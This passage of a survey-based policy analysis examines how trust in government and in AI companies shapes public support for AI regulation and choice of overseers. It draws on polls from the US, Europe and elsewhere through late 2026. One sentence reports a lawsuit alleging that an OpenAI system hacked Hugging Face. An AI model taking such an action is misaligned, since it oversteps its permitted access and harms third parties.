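The table shows the direction of each result after the researchers' adjustments, apart from the biometric survey:

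| Study | What people could support | Distrust of government goes with | Distrust of companies goes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullock and colleagues, US, 2023 | Slowing AI | Less support | More support |
| Bullock and colleagues, US, 2023 | Banning some AI | Less support | Slightly more, or no clear difference |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, seven countries, 2025 | "AI requires regulation" | No clear difference | No clear difference, or slightly less |
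| Miranda Olivares and colleagues, Spain, 2025 | Regulating AI to prevent risks | No clear difference (Spanish institutions), less support (European Parliament) | Not included |
| König and colleagues, Germany | Hard regulation | Less support | No clear difference |
| König and colleagues, Germany | Soft regulation | More support relative to hard regulation | Less support |
| Cremaschi and colleagues, published 2025 | Regulating AI in public life | Less support | Not known |
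| Pande and Taeihagh, Singapore | Using autonomous systems (not regulation) | Less willingness | Not included |

People who distrust government often support AI regulation less than others do, or show no clear difference. The main exceptions are policies that limit the state's own use of AI, the preference for soft over hard rules in Germany, and the tentative Spanish finding about incompetent politicians. The evidence that distrust of companies raises demand for regulation comes almost entirely from one American survey about slowing AI.

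None of these studies reports whether people who distrust *other people* want more AI regulation, the original claim of Aghion and colleagues. Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents how much they trusted other people but left the answers out of their regression. Including them would test the claim in seven countries. The effect is likely to be small, as it was in Pitlik and Kouba's data on business generally.

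## Did Americans' views change when the party in power changed?

The 2024 election allows a better test than comparing trusting people with distrustful ones. When Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025, Democrats lost confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and Republicans gained some. The table shows Pew Research Center's figures for the share of each party with little or no confidence. Pew counts independents with the party they lean towards.

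| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% | −9 |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% | +20 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% | −7 |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% | +6 |

Most of the change in Americans' views doesn't show in national totals, because the parties moved in opposite directions. A Fox News poll (2026) found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the government on AI in January 2026, barely changed since 2023. But Kasperowicz's *Regulate AI?* reports that in 2023 Republicans were far more doubtful than Democrats that the government could do the job right.

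The reversal had happened by March 2025, two months after the inauguration, when 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI effectively (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). That survey question differed from the one in the table, but the speed of the change suggests that people were reacting more to who was in charge than to anything the new government had done about AI. Democrats did not distrust all regulators, since 54% of them trusted the European Union to regulate AI.

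If distrust of government lowers demand for regulation, Democrats should now want less AI regulation than they did under Biden, and Republicans should want more.

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February–March 2026 survey, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Democrats appear to be an exception, since they had less confidence in the regulator than Republicans but were more likely to say it had done too little. But the survey was conducted after the election, so on its own it can't show whether views changed, and "too little" can mean several things.

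### What "too little" means

A person's answer can change just because her view of the existing rules has changed. Suppose that in 2024 a Democrat wanted regulation at level 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and thought it was at level 5. By 2026 she trusts the government less and wants only level 6, but she thinks regulation has fallen to level 3. She is now more likely to say there is "too little" regulation, even though she wants less than before, because the gap between what she wants and what she thinks exists has grown from 2 to 3.

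A Democrat who says the government is doing "too little" to regulate AI may also just be expressing disapproval of the president. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump defeated, would have done a better job than Trump on AI regulation, and 73% of Democrats said she would, compared with 8% of Republicans. Since 77% of Democrats said "too little", at least half of Democrats (73 + 77 − 100) gave both answers. They might not want to give this government more power.

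AI regulation was still the least partisan of the eight policy areas in that question. The gap between the parties was 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy.

In polls since January 2025, Democrats and Republicans have disagreed more when judging the government than when saying what they want. This fits the idea that answering "too little" partly expresses disapproval of the administration.

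Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Americans thought neither businesses nor the government was doing enough about AI. In October 2026, the University of Southern California's Annenberg poll asked 2,980 Americans a similar question, and 76% thought the government was doing too little (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers*).

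Other polls measured views on the policy itself, including a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll on strict regulation, a Vanderbilt University poll described in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table also includes two surveys discussed below, one on government tests and one on whether the AI industry should be more regulated.

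| What people said | When | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Judging the government* | | | | |
| It is not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac) | April 2025 | 83% | 57% | +26 |
| It has done too little (Annenberg) | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| It is doing too little (Southern California) | October 2026 | 86% | 68% | +18 |
| *Judging the policy* | | | | |
| The government should strictly regulate AI (Massachusetts) | April 2025 | 66% | 54% | +12 |
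| New AI programs should have to pass tests | July–August 2025 | 81% | 84% | −3 |
| The AI industry should be more regulated | March 2026 | 86% | 77% | +9 |
| In favour of regulating AI (Vanderbilt) | March 2026 | 56% | 61% | −5 |
| Wants more regulation of AI (Navigator) | October 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 |

The average gap is about 23 points when people judge the government and about 5 when they judge the policy. The polls differ in other ways, including how they treat independents who lean towards a party, but every gap on the government questions is larger than every gap on the policy questions. So we can't tell from Annenberg's 77% whether Democrats want more regulation than they used to.

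### The same question under both presidents

YouGov asked the same question before and after the change of president about whether various industries should be more regulated, less regulated, or neither. The table shows the share who wanted the AI industry to be more regulated, with the share who wanted it "much more" regulated in brackets. The figures come from YouGov's *Regulation of Industries* (2024) and *Industry Regulation* (2026).

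| | September 2024 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 80% (61%) | 86% (69%) | +6 (+8) |
| Independents | 70% (48%) | 76% (55%) | +6 (+7) |
| Republicans | 65% (37%) | 77% (57%) | +12 (+20) |

Demand for AI regulation rose in both parties, and more among Republicans. Political scientists would expect the Republican increase but not the Democratic one. However, the actual change among Democrats could easily be zero, since the margin of error for these changes is about 8 points for Democrats and 11 for Republicans.

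The 20-point jump in the share of Republicans who wanted much more regulation is probably exaggerated. If we group people by how they voted, or planned to vote, in 2024, that share rose by only 9 points among Trump supporters and 8 among Harris supporters.

Some of the increase is also unrelated to who is president. YouGov's *Regulation of Industries* (2023) found that 58% of all respondents wanted more regulation of AI in February 2023. This rose to 72% in September 2024 and 79% in March 2026, so demand rose faster under Biden than afterwards.

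Comparing AI with other industries can help separate people's views on AI from their views on regulation generally. YouGov asked the same respondents about many industries, and the next table shows how the share wanting more regulation changed for eight of them.

| Industry | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI | +6 | +12 |
| Health insurance | +5 | +18 |
| Oil and gas | +4 | +14 |
| Tobacco | −3 | +13 |
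| Firearms | −6 | +12 |
| Pharmaceuticals | −10 | +12 |
| Social media | +1 | +11 |
| Pornography | −5 | +6 |

Republicans became more favourable to regulating every one of these industries, even oil and firearms. Excluding AI, support rose by an average of 12 points among Republicans and fell by 2 among Democrats. This fits the idea that people accept regulation more readily when their own party is in charge of it. It also fits Rudolph and Evans's finding that trust affects conservatives' support for a policy most when the policy goes against their principles.

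Republicans' demand for regulating AI rose exactly as much as their demand for regulating other industries, so on this evidence their shift was not specific to AI. Democrats moved 8 points further towards regulation on AI than on the other industries, so something about AI itself seems to have outweighed any reluctance to give Trump's government more power.

The eight rows are not independent evidence, though. If YouGov happened to reach unusually pro-regulation Republicans in March 2026, all the numbers in that column would be too high. Only 171 Republicans answered the question about AI that month. Grouping people by vote instead of party gives similar results, but the respondents are largely the same. On the seven other industries, the average change was +10 among Trump supporters and about zero among Harris supporters.

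### Support for specific rules

YouGov's question has the same weakness as the "too little" wording, but milder. "More regulated" means more regulated than now, and people's beliefs about how much regulation exists now may have changed. Asking whether they support a specific rule avoids this problem.

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland asked Americans about the same six proposals in early 2024 and in July–August 2025. Unusually for a survey, respondents read a briefing and the strongest arguments on both sides before answering. One proposal would require AI programs used for important decisions, such as who gets a loan or whether an insurer pays for treatment, to pass tests before coming into general use. The government or an independent body it had approved would run the tests.

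The 2025 figures are from the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), and the 2024 figures are from an earlier summary by the same organization.

| Proposal | Democrats in favour | Change | Republicans in favour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before AI programs are used for important decisions | 88% → 81% | −7 | 76% → 84% | +8 |
| Government audits of such programs already in use | 82% → 78% | −4 | 74% → 82% | +8 |
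| Companies must tell the government how they trained their AI, if asked | 81% → 76% | −5 | 67% → 77% | +10 |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video) | 85% → 81% | −4 | 83% → 83% | 0 |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign adverts | 86% → 78% | −8 | 83% → 83% | 0 |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 85% → 77% | −8 | 77% → 75% | −2 |

This is the best evidence so far that confidence in the government affects how much AI regulation people want. Support among Democrats fell for all six proposals. Support among Republicans rose for the three that let federal officials inspect AI programs or demand information about them, where confidence in those officials should matter most. Republican support for the deepfake rules did not rise, although with 83% already in favour there was less room for an increase.

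Republicans were not following their leaders, either. The survey took place soon after the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended against regulation.

In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Republicans found all five arguments against the tests more convincing than Democrats did, but still supported the tests slightly more than Democrats. The argument that the most Democrats found convincing (69%) was that federal bureaucrats could build their own bias into the tests. Between 54% and 60% of Democrats found the other four convincing, which were mostly about innovation, markets and existing laws. Democrats had an obvious reason to worry about biased officials under Trump, but without the 2024 figures we can't tell whether they worried any less under Biden.

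The argument that AI companies are often reckless and cut corners on safety testing convinced more people in both parties, 84% of Democrats and 86% of Republicans. Steven Kull, director of the Program for Public Consultation, said the public is wary of government regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI" (Program for Public Consultation, 2025). His statement is close to the view of Aghion and colleagues that government is bad but business is worse.

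These results call for some caution because the Program for Public Consultation surveyed registered voters in 2024 but all adults in 2025. People who aren't registered to vote tend to be less interested in politics, and including them might have lowered support among Democrats even if nobody had changed their mind. But that wouldn't explain why Republican support rose, and it shouldn't much affect the difference between the parties. Support for the tests was 12 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans in 2024, and 3 points lower in 2025.

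In 2025, 85% of people in the most Democratic states supported the tests, compared with 74% in the most Republican ones, even though Republicans were slightly more supportive than Democrats. Independents may account for some of this discrepancy, since only 63% of them were in favour. But the survey also had only about 1,200 respondents, from panels that people had chosen to join, so differences of a few points between groups may mean nothing.

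### Democrats' trust in companies fell too

The change of president is an imperfect test of how trust in government affects support for regulation, because trust in AI companies changed too. Democrats lost confidence in the companies, which economists would expect to make them want more regulation, while Republicans gained confidence, which should make them want less. In both parties, this should partly offset the effect of changed trust in government.

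We can estimate what should be left using Bullock and colleagues' results on support for slowing AI. If confidence follows a bell curve within each party, Pew's figures imply that Democrats' confidence fell by about 0.54 standard deviations for the government and 0.16 for companies. Republicans' confidence rose by about 0.25 and 0.18. Bullock and colleagues' coefficients were 0.23 for their government trust index, 0.09 for the single trust question and −0.27 for trust in companies. For Democrats, using the index, the expected change in support is:

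(−0.54 × 0.23) + (−0.16 × −0.27) = −0.12 + 0.04 = −0.08 standard deviations

| Expected change in support for slowing AI (standard deviations) | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Using the index | −0.08 | +0.01 |
| Using the single trust question | −0.01 | −0.03 |

A change of −0.08 would lower the share of Democrats who want regulation by about 3 percentage points at most, which is too small for any of these surveys to detect reliably. YouGov's finding that Democrats wanted slightly more regulation in 2026 therefore hardly counts against the political scientists' findings. If the coefficients are right, even a 20-point fall in confidence would not have turned Democrats against regulating AI.

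Support for specific rules changed more than this, falling by an average of 6 points among Democrats and rising by an average of 4 among Republicans. Perhaps confidence affects support for government inspections more than support for slowing AI. Differences between the samples may also have exaggerated the changes.

Fear of AI, the strongest predictor of support for regulation in Bullock and colleagues' data, also changed. Anderson and Bishop report that the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life fell 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50%. Among Democrats, it rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Democrats' growing concern could explain why their support for regulating AI held up while their support for regulating other industries slipped.

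Republicans became less worried about AI and more trusting of AI companies. Both changes should have lowered their demand for regulation, but it rose in both YouGov's data and the Maryland surveys. Of the attitudes considered here, only their growing confidence in the government would push demand up.

### Partisan views of AI companies

Republicans and Democrats had almost the same opinion of AI companies in 2024. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a gap has since opened in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of the 100 most visible companies in America. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also grew in the same direction for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X. In the past year, 44% of Republicans had come to see AI more positively, compared with 35% of Democrats.

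The newspaper's claim that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies is exaggerated, given the 35% figure, and it isn't true of every company. Anthropic, which first entered the ranking in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point and came 15th overall, while OpenAI came 68th. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use its technology for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

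Perhaps people judge AI companies partly by how close they seem to be to the president. If so, distrust of companies and distrust of government are becoming harder to separate, because a Democrat who distrusts OpenAI may be thinking of Trump. Poll results about one company can't establish this, but pollsters could test it by asking about several companies by name and checking whether trust differs between those on good terms with the administration and the rest.

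### Divisions among Republicans

Many Republicans do not trust even a Republican administration to regulate AI. In the January 2026 Fox News poll, the main groups with majority confidence in federal regulation of AI were supporters of Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement (57%), Republican men (55%) and people who called themselves very conservative (52%). Republicans as a whole were not among them, which implies that Republican women were a good deal less confident than Republican men.

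MAGA supporters' distrust of government appears to depend on who runs it. Their place at the top is surprising because their movement is known for its suspicion of federal agencies.

If confidence in the regulator raises demand for regulation, MAGA supporters should want more AI regulation than other Republicans do. But they may not, because someone who trusts the government completely may still want it to help American companies beat foreign competitors. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which many Americans, and Trump's voters in particular, prioritized keeping a lead over China and other countries. In the same poll, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind.

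Republicans are also divided on the pace of AI. In a September 2026 poll described by Labow, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 76% of Democrats. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to innovation, worker protection and human control of AI. The parties disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries.

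### The months before the midterms

Demand for regulation was still rising in the autumn of 2026. In October, Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, while only 12% wanted less. In Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64% of likely voters in September thought the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61% in March, and 26% wanted the government to leave AI to the free market.

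This happened while few people thought well of the politicians who would write the rules. Labow reports that 31% of adults approved of how Trump was dealing with AI. Asked which party they trusted to handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said neither could do a good job. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) describes an October Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough. Most also wanted new regulations.

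People who think politicians aren't taking a danger seriously doubt the government's willingness to act, but not necessarily its ability. They could well have little confidence in the government and still strongly want regulation, because passing a law is one way to make it act. Pew's question about confidence doesn't separate these two kinds of doubt, and the change of president may have affected them differently. Democrats may have concluded that the new government was unwilling to regulate AI, but not that federal agencies were unable to.

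Distrust of companies was even more widespread, at least on data centres. In the poll reported by Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies *at all* to do what is best for society when developing them, and 59% said the same of the national government. Most Republicans did not trust the companies, though they were slightly less negative than other people about both.

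Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of technology companies a key predictor of wanting regulation. They may be right, but the figures they give show only that both attitudes are common. Daily AI users were less negative about the companies than other people were, but 73% of them still said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

### Governing parties in other countries

The 25-country survey by Poushter and colleagues showed that people in some other countries, like Americans, trust regulators more when their own party is in power. In a handful of these countries, people who did not support the governing party were less likely to answer the question, so some of the difference there may reflect uncertainty rather than distrust.

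Party also affects which foreign regulators people trust. Only a third of Republicans trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, a far smaller share than among Democrats. 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China. In a Fox News poll of May 2026, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently.

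Right-wing populist parties can help show whether confidence in regulation depends more on ideology or on having one's party in power. Their supporters are often hostile to officials and experts, which might make them distrust any regulator. But in early 2025 such parties led the governments of Italy and Hungary, while in Germany and France they were in opposition. If power matters more, Italians who support Giorgia Meloni's party should have more confidence in their country's regulation of AI than other Italians do, and supporters of the Alternative for Germany should have less than other Germans. The high confidence of MAGA supporters suggests that power matters more, but the US is only one country, and Trump's supporters may have had particular reasons to trust him on AI.

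## Whom do people want to oversee AI?

As of December 2026, the EU, China and the US oversee AI in different ways. The EU has a binding law, the AI Act, and since August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). China's government promotes AI and keeps it under central political control. The US has no general AI law. An executive order asks companies to let the government preview powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The testing framework is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised it in August without publishing it. In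 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

AI companies also regulate themselves. In September, six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made a joint commitment with the White House to strengthen their internal safety controls and accept independent audits. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitment. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

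Distrust may affect people's choice among these overseers more than how much regulation they want. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, trust in government and trust in technology companies were not clearly linked to support for regulating AI, but both were linked to whom people wanted to write the rules.

### Governments or companies

Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in the same survey. They showed each person nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare, and asked which proposal in each pair the person preferred. The proposals varied in three ways:

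- its purpose (strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening technological innovation)
- who would develop it (government authorities or technology firms)
- where it would apply (nationally or internationally)

People chose a proposal 12.5 percentage points more often if its goal was safety than if its goal was innovation. Having governments instead of firms develop the rules added 2.9 points, as did regulating internationally instead of nationally.

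These numbers understate how strongly people preferred safety when they had to choose, because the two proposals sometimes had the same purpose. There are eight possible proposals, and the survey never paired one with itself. Each proposal therefore had seven possible partners, of which three shared its purpose and four did not. So the purpose could affect the choice in only 4/7 of pairs, and the gap in those pairs must have been:

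12.5 ÷ (4/7) ≈ 22 points

In other words, people chose safety over innovation about 61% of the time. The same calculation gives 52.5% for governments over firms.

That is a surprisingly small majority for governments. It means that people cared much more about what the rules were for than about who wrote them. Someone who cares mostly about safety will often pick a proposal from technology firms just because the other one is for innovation, so the result doesn't mean that nearly half of people want self-regulation.

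Adding up Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates shows how often people would choose each of four kinds of rules over a random alternative. A figure of 50% would mean that people neither liked nor disliked that kind.

| Rules | Closest real example | All seven countries | US | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For safety, by governments, international | The EU's AI Act | 59% | 60% | 65% | 54% |
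| For safety, by firms, national | The US companies' joint commitment | 53% | 57% | 56% | 47% |
| For innovation, by governments, national | China's approach (roughly) | 44% | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| For innovation, by firms, national | The US approach in 2025 | 41% | 40% | 35% | 46% |

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy is badly out of line with what Americans want. That conclusion fits the innovation-focused approach they had in mind. But the joint commitment of September 2026 is at least nominally about safety, and by these estimates Americans would choose rules like it almost as often as rules like the EU's.

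I would not expect real companies to get off so lightly, though.

The researchers told respondents what each proposal was for. Outside an experiment, people have to judge this for themselves, and someone who distrusts AI companies may assume that a company's safety rules exist to protect the company. The experiment therefore probably understates how much distrust of companies matters.

The preference for governments also appeared mostly after the first topic. Respondents saw the three topics in a random order, and the preference was 4.0 points stronger in the second and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first. Since the average across all three was 2.9 points, the preference in the first topic must have been about 0.6 points, well within the margin of error. Perhaps many people had no opinion about who should write AI rules until they had answered a few questions about it.

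### Who prefers governments?

People with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for government rules. People with more confidence in technology companies had a weaker preference, but even they slightly preferred governments. Many people who trust companies also trust their government, which helps explain this.

Lundgren and Tallberg describe these comparisons as exploratory, and they looked at each kind of trust separately. They don't say whether they compared people only with others in the same country. If they didn't, some of the difference may come from China, where people seem to trust their government a lot and strongly prefer government rules.

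Left-wing and right-wing respondents differed only modestly, although the researchers had expected the left to favour government more strongly. Social position made a bigger difference. The preference for governments was 8.6 points stronger among people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. It was also stronger among people who knew more about AI.

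The preference for governments also varied by topic. It was 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare, but only 0.6 for the workplace, which is not statistically significant. If people chose an overseer mainly based on whom they distrusted, we might expect the preference for governments to be strongest for the workplace, where companies are the main users of AI, and weaker for policing, since the police are part of the government. But the experiment offered no independent body to oversee the police. The only alternative to the government was a technology firm, which may want to sell the police its software.

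The countries differed too. The table shows how many percentage points more often people chose the first option than the second:

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | +1.3 (not significant) | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| UK | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| US | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 (not significant) |
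| India | +3.0 (borderline) | +1.6 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) | +7.0 |

China accounts for about half of the overall preference for governments. In the other six countries, the average is only 1.6 points.

Only Brazil has a statistically significant preference for firms, though South Africa's estimate is slightly larger and less certain. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look for alternatives to the state where it is poorly equipped to govern a complex technology. This is plausible and fits the finding that Americans who doubt the government's power over AI are less keen to slow AI down.

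The evidence for this explanation is thin, however. Lundgren and Tallberg cite a study of Ugandans' preferences between foreign aid and government programmes, but Brazilians who prefer self-regulation are choosing the companies that the rules are supposed to restrain, not an outsider such as a foreign donor. The preference for firms in Brazil and South Africa also appeared only for the workplace, although people who think their state is too weak to regulate AI should doubt its ability to do so in policing and warfare too. India has the lowest income level of the seven countries, yet Indians showed no preference for firms. The survey didn't ask people how capable they thought their government was, so it can't show whether the explanation is right.

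### Independent experts

Someone who distrusts both companies and the government had no good option in that experiment. American polls have offered more choices.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on American competitiveness in technology, surveyed Americans in 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to. The figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose more than one tester, and many who chose experts may also have wanted the government involved.

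Far more people wanted experts than the government to test AI, but a slight majority (54%) still wanted the government to write the rules. Almost as many (53%) wanted companies to work together on a shared set of rules, while only 16% wanted each company to write its own. People may prefer shared rules because they expect competitors to hold each other accountable. Many economists would worry instead that established companies would write rules to keep new ones out.

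Americans seem to share this worry when asked about it in a survey. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,690 adults, in which 43% said the regulations that AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies. Another 9% said the proposals were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% said they were designed to do both equally, and 33% didn't know enough to say.

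The poll found very broad support for outside checks:

| Proposal or question | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Companies must publish their safety test results | 89% support |
| Independent experts must review the most powerful systems before release | 89% support |
| The federal government may block a system found to pose a risk | 80% support |
| Who should have the final say when the government and companies disagree about safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |

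The last two rows show how much the wording matters. If a system has been "found to pose a risk", someone has already established the danger, so people don't have to trust the government's judgement. When the government and the companies disagree about the danger, support for the government falls to 49%, but most of the others aren't sure, and few side with the companies.

Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe. The question was probably about the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models a week before the poll. Most people (56%) weren't familiar enough with the case to have an opinion, while 30% trusted the government more and 14% trusted Anthropic more. People with an opinion therefore favoured the government by about two to one, even in a dispute with one named company and under an administration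 that many Americans distrusted.

In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing it as quickly as possible. Since 79% also said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries, at least 59% (80 + 79 − 100) held both views. But Gallup didn't specify the rules, and people might be less willing to accept slower development for some rules than for others.

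Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI. The most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies. The survey was for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against unrestricted development of advanced AI, but its results on this point are close to Gallup's.

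The exception was people who knew least about what AI can do, whose first choice was the technology companies. Together with Lundgren and Tallberg's finding about knowledge, this suggests that some support for self-regulation comes from people who know little about AI and assume that its makers understand it best. These people don't necessarily think the companies have good intentions.

People may still not be satisfied with the independent experts they are getting. Under the joint commitment, AI companies hire their own auditors. An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to go easy on it, and people who distrust the companies may not consider such an auditor independent. None of these polls asked who should choose or pay the experts.

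### State or federal government?

Americans who distrust the federal government can also turn to their state. Duball reports that state legislatures have kept passing AI laws, mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions, while Congress is at an impasse. Some members of Congress want to stop the states. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state laws for three years. Such preemption was still in dispute in late November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025.

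More people oppose federal preemption of state AI laws than support it, but the size of the gap depends on the question. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) lists a November 2025 poll in which 57% opposed using a military spending bill to block state AI laws and 19% supported it. Some of the opponents may have objected to the use of a military bill. YouGov (2026) asked more simply whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, and 40% opposed this, 31% supported it and 30% weren't sure.

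Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules on AI, presents these polls as evidence that voters trust the states more. A May 2025 poll on its list supports this directly, since 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI appropriately. But people who want AI regulated have a reason to oppose preemption even if they don't especially trust the states, because without a federal law, blocking state laws would leave very few rules. A better question would be whether people would accept preemption if Congress passed equally strict rules.

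People who want more regulation don't always defend state laws. In YouGov's survey, 75% wanted AI to be more regulated and 40% said they opposed preempting state laws, so at least 35% wanted more regulation but did not say they opposed preemption. Many of them may not have thought about which level of government should be responsible.

This also helps explain the Fox News poll in which the tech industry was the most popular overseer, with 28%. Voters were divided over who should be in charge, as *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports, but 61% chose some part of government, which the poll split into state governments, Congress and the president. About 1 in 10 didn't want AI regulated at all.

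Women and younger voters were more likely than other voters to choose the industry to oversee AI, yet women and voters under 30 were also among the most likely to want a slower pace. So some people may want caution because they fear the technology itself, not because they distrust the companies, and they can still think those companies are best placed to control it.

### Courts

Courts can restrain AI companies without a new regulator. If a company is liable for the harm its AI does, victims can sue, and the company has a financial reason to be careful. Someone who distrusts both companies and politicians has reason to like this approach, because it doesn't depend on officials deciding to act. But courts usually act after the harm is done, victims have to show who caused it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

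AI companies already face this risk. Duball reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, and that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit because its AI hacked another company, Hugging Face. Both cases also show how unclear the law is.

The polls provide very little evidence on whether people want courts to oversee AI. Fox News, Gallup, and Lundgren and Tallberg didn't offer courts as an option. The closest result on Public Citizen's list is from August 2024, when 77% of voters wanted candidates for federal office to be able to sue to take down deceptive AI-generated content that used their voice or likeness. This result concerns a narrow right for politicians and doesn't show whether people would choose lawsuits over a regulator.

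### Foreign and international overseers

International rules could appeal to people who distrust their own government. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to share control because their countries have more to lose. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare (5.0 points), where one country's restraint does little good if its enemies don't follow.

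People with more confidence in the United Nations preferred international rules slightly more. This preference depended more on whether people agreed that their country should cooperate on global problems even if it lost some sovereignty. Those who disagreed showed essentially no preference for international rules.

Trusting a particular foreign power is different from wanting shared rules. Across 25 countries in 2025, Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found these medians:

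| Regulator | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 53% | 34% |
| US | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

The EU's lead comes partly from people outside it. A median of 54% trusted the EU in the nine member countries surveyed, compared with 48% in the other countries. Among Americans, 43% trusted the EU and 44% trusted their own country.

However, these answers probably reflect what people think of the EU or the US as a whole, and may have little to do with AI policy. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Turkey, the equivalent figures for the US were 57% and 12%. Few of these people are likely to have compared the AI Act with American policy.

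Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Europe show that distrust can be selective. Among supporters of the Alternative for Germany, 43% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of other Germans. But supporters of many of these parties trusted the US to do so more than other people did. They didn't object to powerful regulators in general, even foreign ones. Who was in charge seems to have mattered more, as it did for Americans when the presidency changed hands.

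In Greece, only 22% trusted their own country to regulate AI, while about 40% trusted the EU, so at least some Greeks who distrust their own government on AI must trust the EU. But trust in the EU was also much lower in Greece than in Germany or the Netherlands, where it was about 70%. Trust in the EU therefore makes up for only part of Greeks' distrust of their own government.

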